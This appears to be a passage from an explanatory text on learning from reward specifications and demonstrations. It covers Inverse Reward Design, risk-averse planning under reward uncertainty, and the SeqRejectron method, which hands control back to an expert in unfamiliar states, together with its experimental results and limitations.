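For 10 weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. In the worst case, every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Both results assume that the person acts optimally and that the learner knows the dynamics. If the commuter's choices were noisy, the learner would have to repeat each question.

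### Planning for several possible rewards

A learner that can't ask can plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward that someone wrote down as evidence about what they wanted. They assume that a designer is likelier to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If w is the true reward, the probability of the written reward is proportional to

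exp( β × true reward, under w, of the behaviour it produces in training )

where β is larger for a more careful designer. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior over true rewards.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that trains on grass and dirt, without considering lava. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is correct, and the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. The learner therefore remains uncertain about lava and plans a route around it. In tests on small grids, a learner that took the written reward literally drove straight through the lava.

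To simplify the calculation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues run the written reward in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and apply maximum-entropy IRL. An analyst who already has a reward posterior from real demonstrations can go straight to planning.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan, including maximising the worst-case reward and comparing each reward with a reference point. The reference point matters because adding a constant to a reward does not change the person's preferences. Suppose one plausible reward gives 0 for the road and −5 for gravel, and another gives −10 for the road and −9 for gravel. The second reward is the worst case for both surfaces, so a worst-case planner chooses gravel. If the road is the reference point, however, gravel is either 5 worse or 1 better, so the cautious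 choice is the road.

The method also needs information that an analyst may not have. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the learner knows which rewards the designer could have chosen and how an agent would behave under each. The learner may also avoid harmless new terrain as firmly as it avoids lava.

### Stopping

Sometimes the best option is to hand control back. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes an algorithm, SeqRejectron, that does this without learning a reward. It uses demonstrations from the training environment and recordings of the same expert in the new environment. These recordings, such as dashcam footage, show states but not actions.

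SeqRejectron first finds the policies that agree with every demonstration. It picks one to follow and a small set of others as validators, chosen so that at least one is likely to act differently before the learner departs from the expert. The learner stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. If the commuter's demonstrations all come from dry days, some policies that fit them slow down for a wet bend and others don't, so the learner would stop at the first wet bend. For experts who act randomly, the algorithm adds up the differences between action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a threshold.

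The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the episode. Even so, guaranteeing that the learner stops in at most 5% of training episodes requires about 39,000 demonstrations, given a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1 for stopping too late. The experiments used 30 demonstrations and approximated the algorithm with a pool of separately trained policies. In these experiments, the expert took over whenever the learner stopped.

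| Task | Change from training | Share of the gap to the expert closed | Episodes stopped in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

The gap is the difference in return between the expert and a cloned policy that never stops. The expert earned part of each score, and a learner that handed control to the expert at the start of every episode would close the whole gap. The method doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the new environment, and after a large change the learner may stop in nearly every episode.

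The choice of validators mattered more than the rule for combining them. On BipedalWalker, clones trained on resampled demonstrations closed only 16% of the gap when used as validators, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the learner. Training validators to disagree with the learner on states from the new environment raised this to 51%. An analyst who uses an ensemble of rewards or dynamics models to detect unfamiliar states could try the same approach.

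Stopping helps only if it happens early enough. When Goel and colleagues shoved the walker once at the start of an episode, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked like those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late did worse than never handing over. The method also assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which would rarely be true for a car already entering a wet bend.
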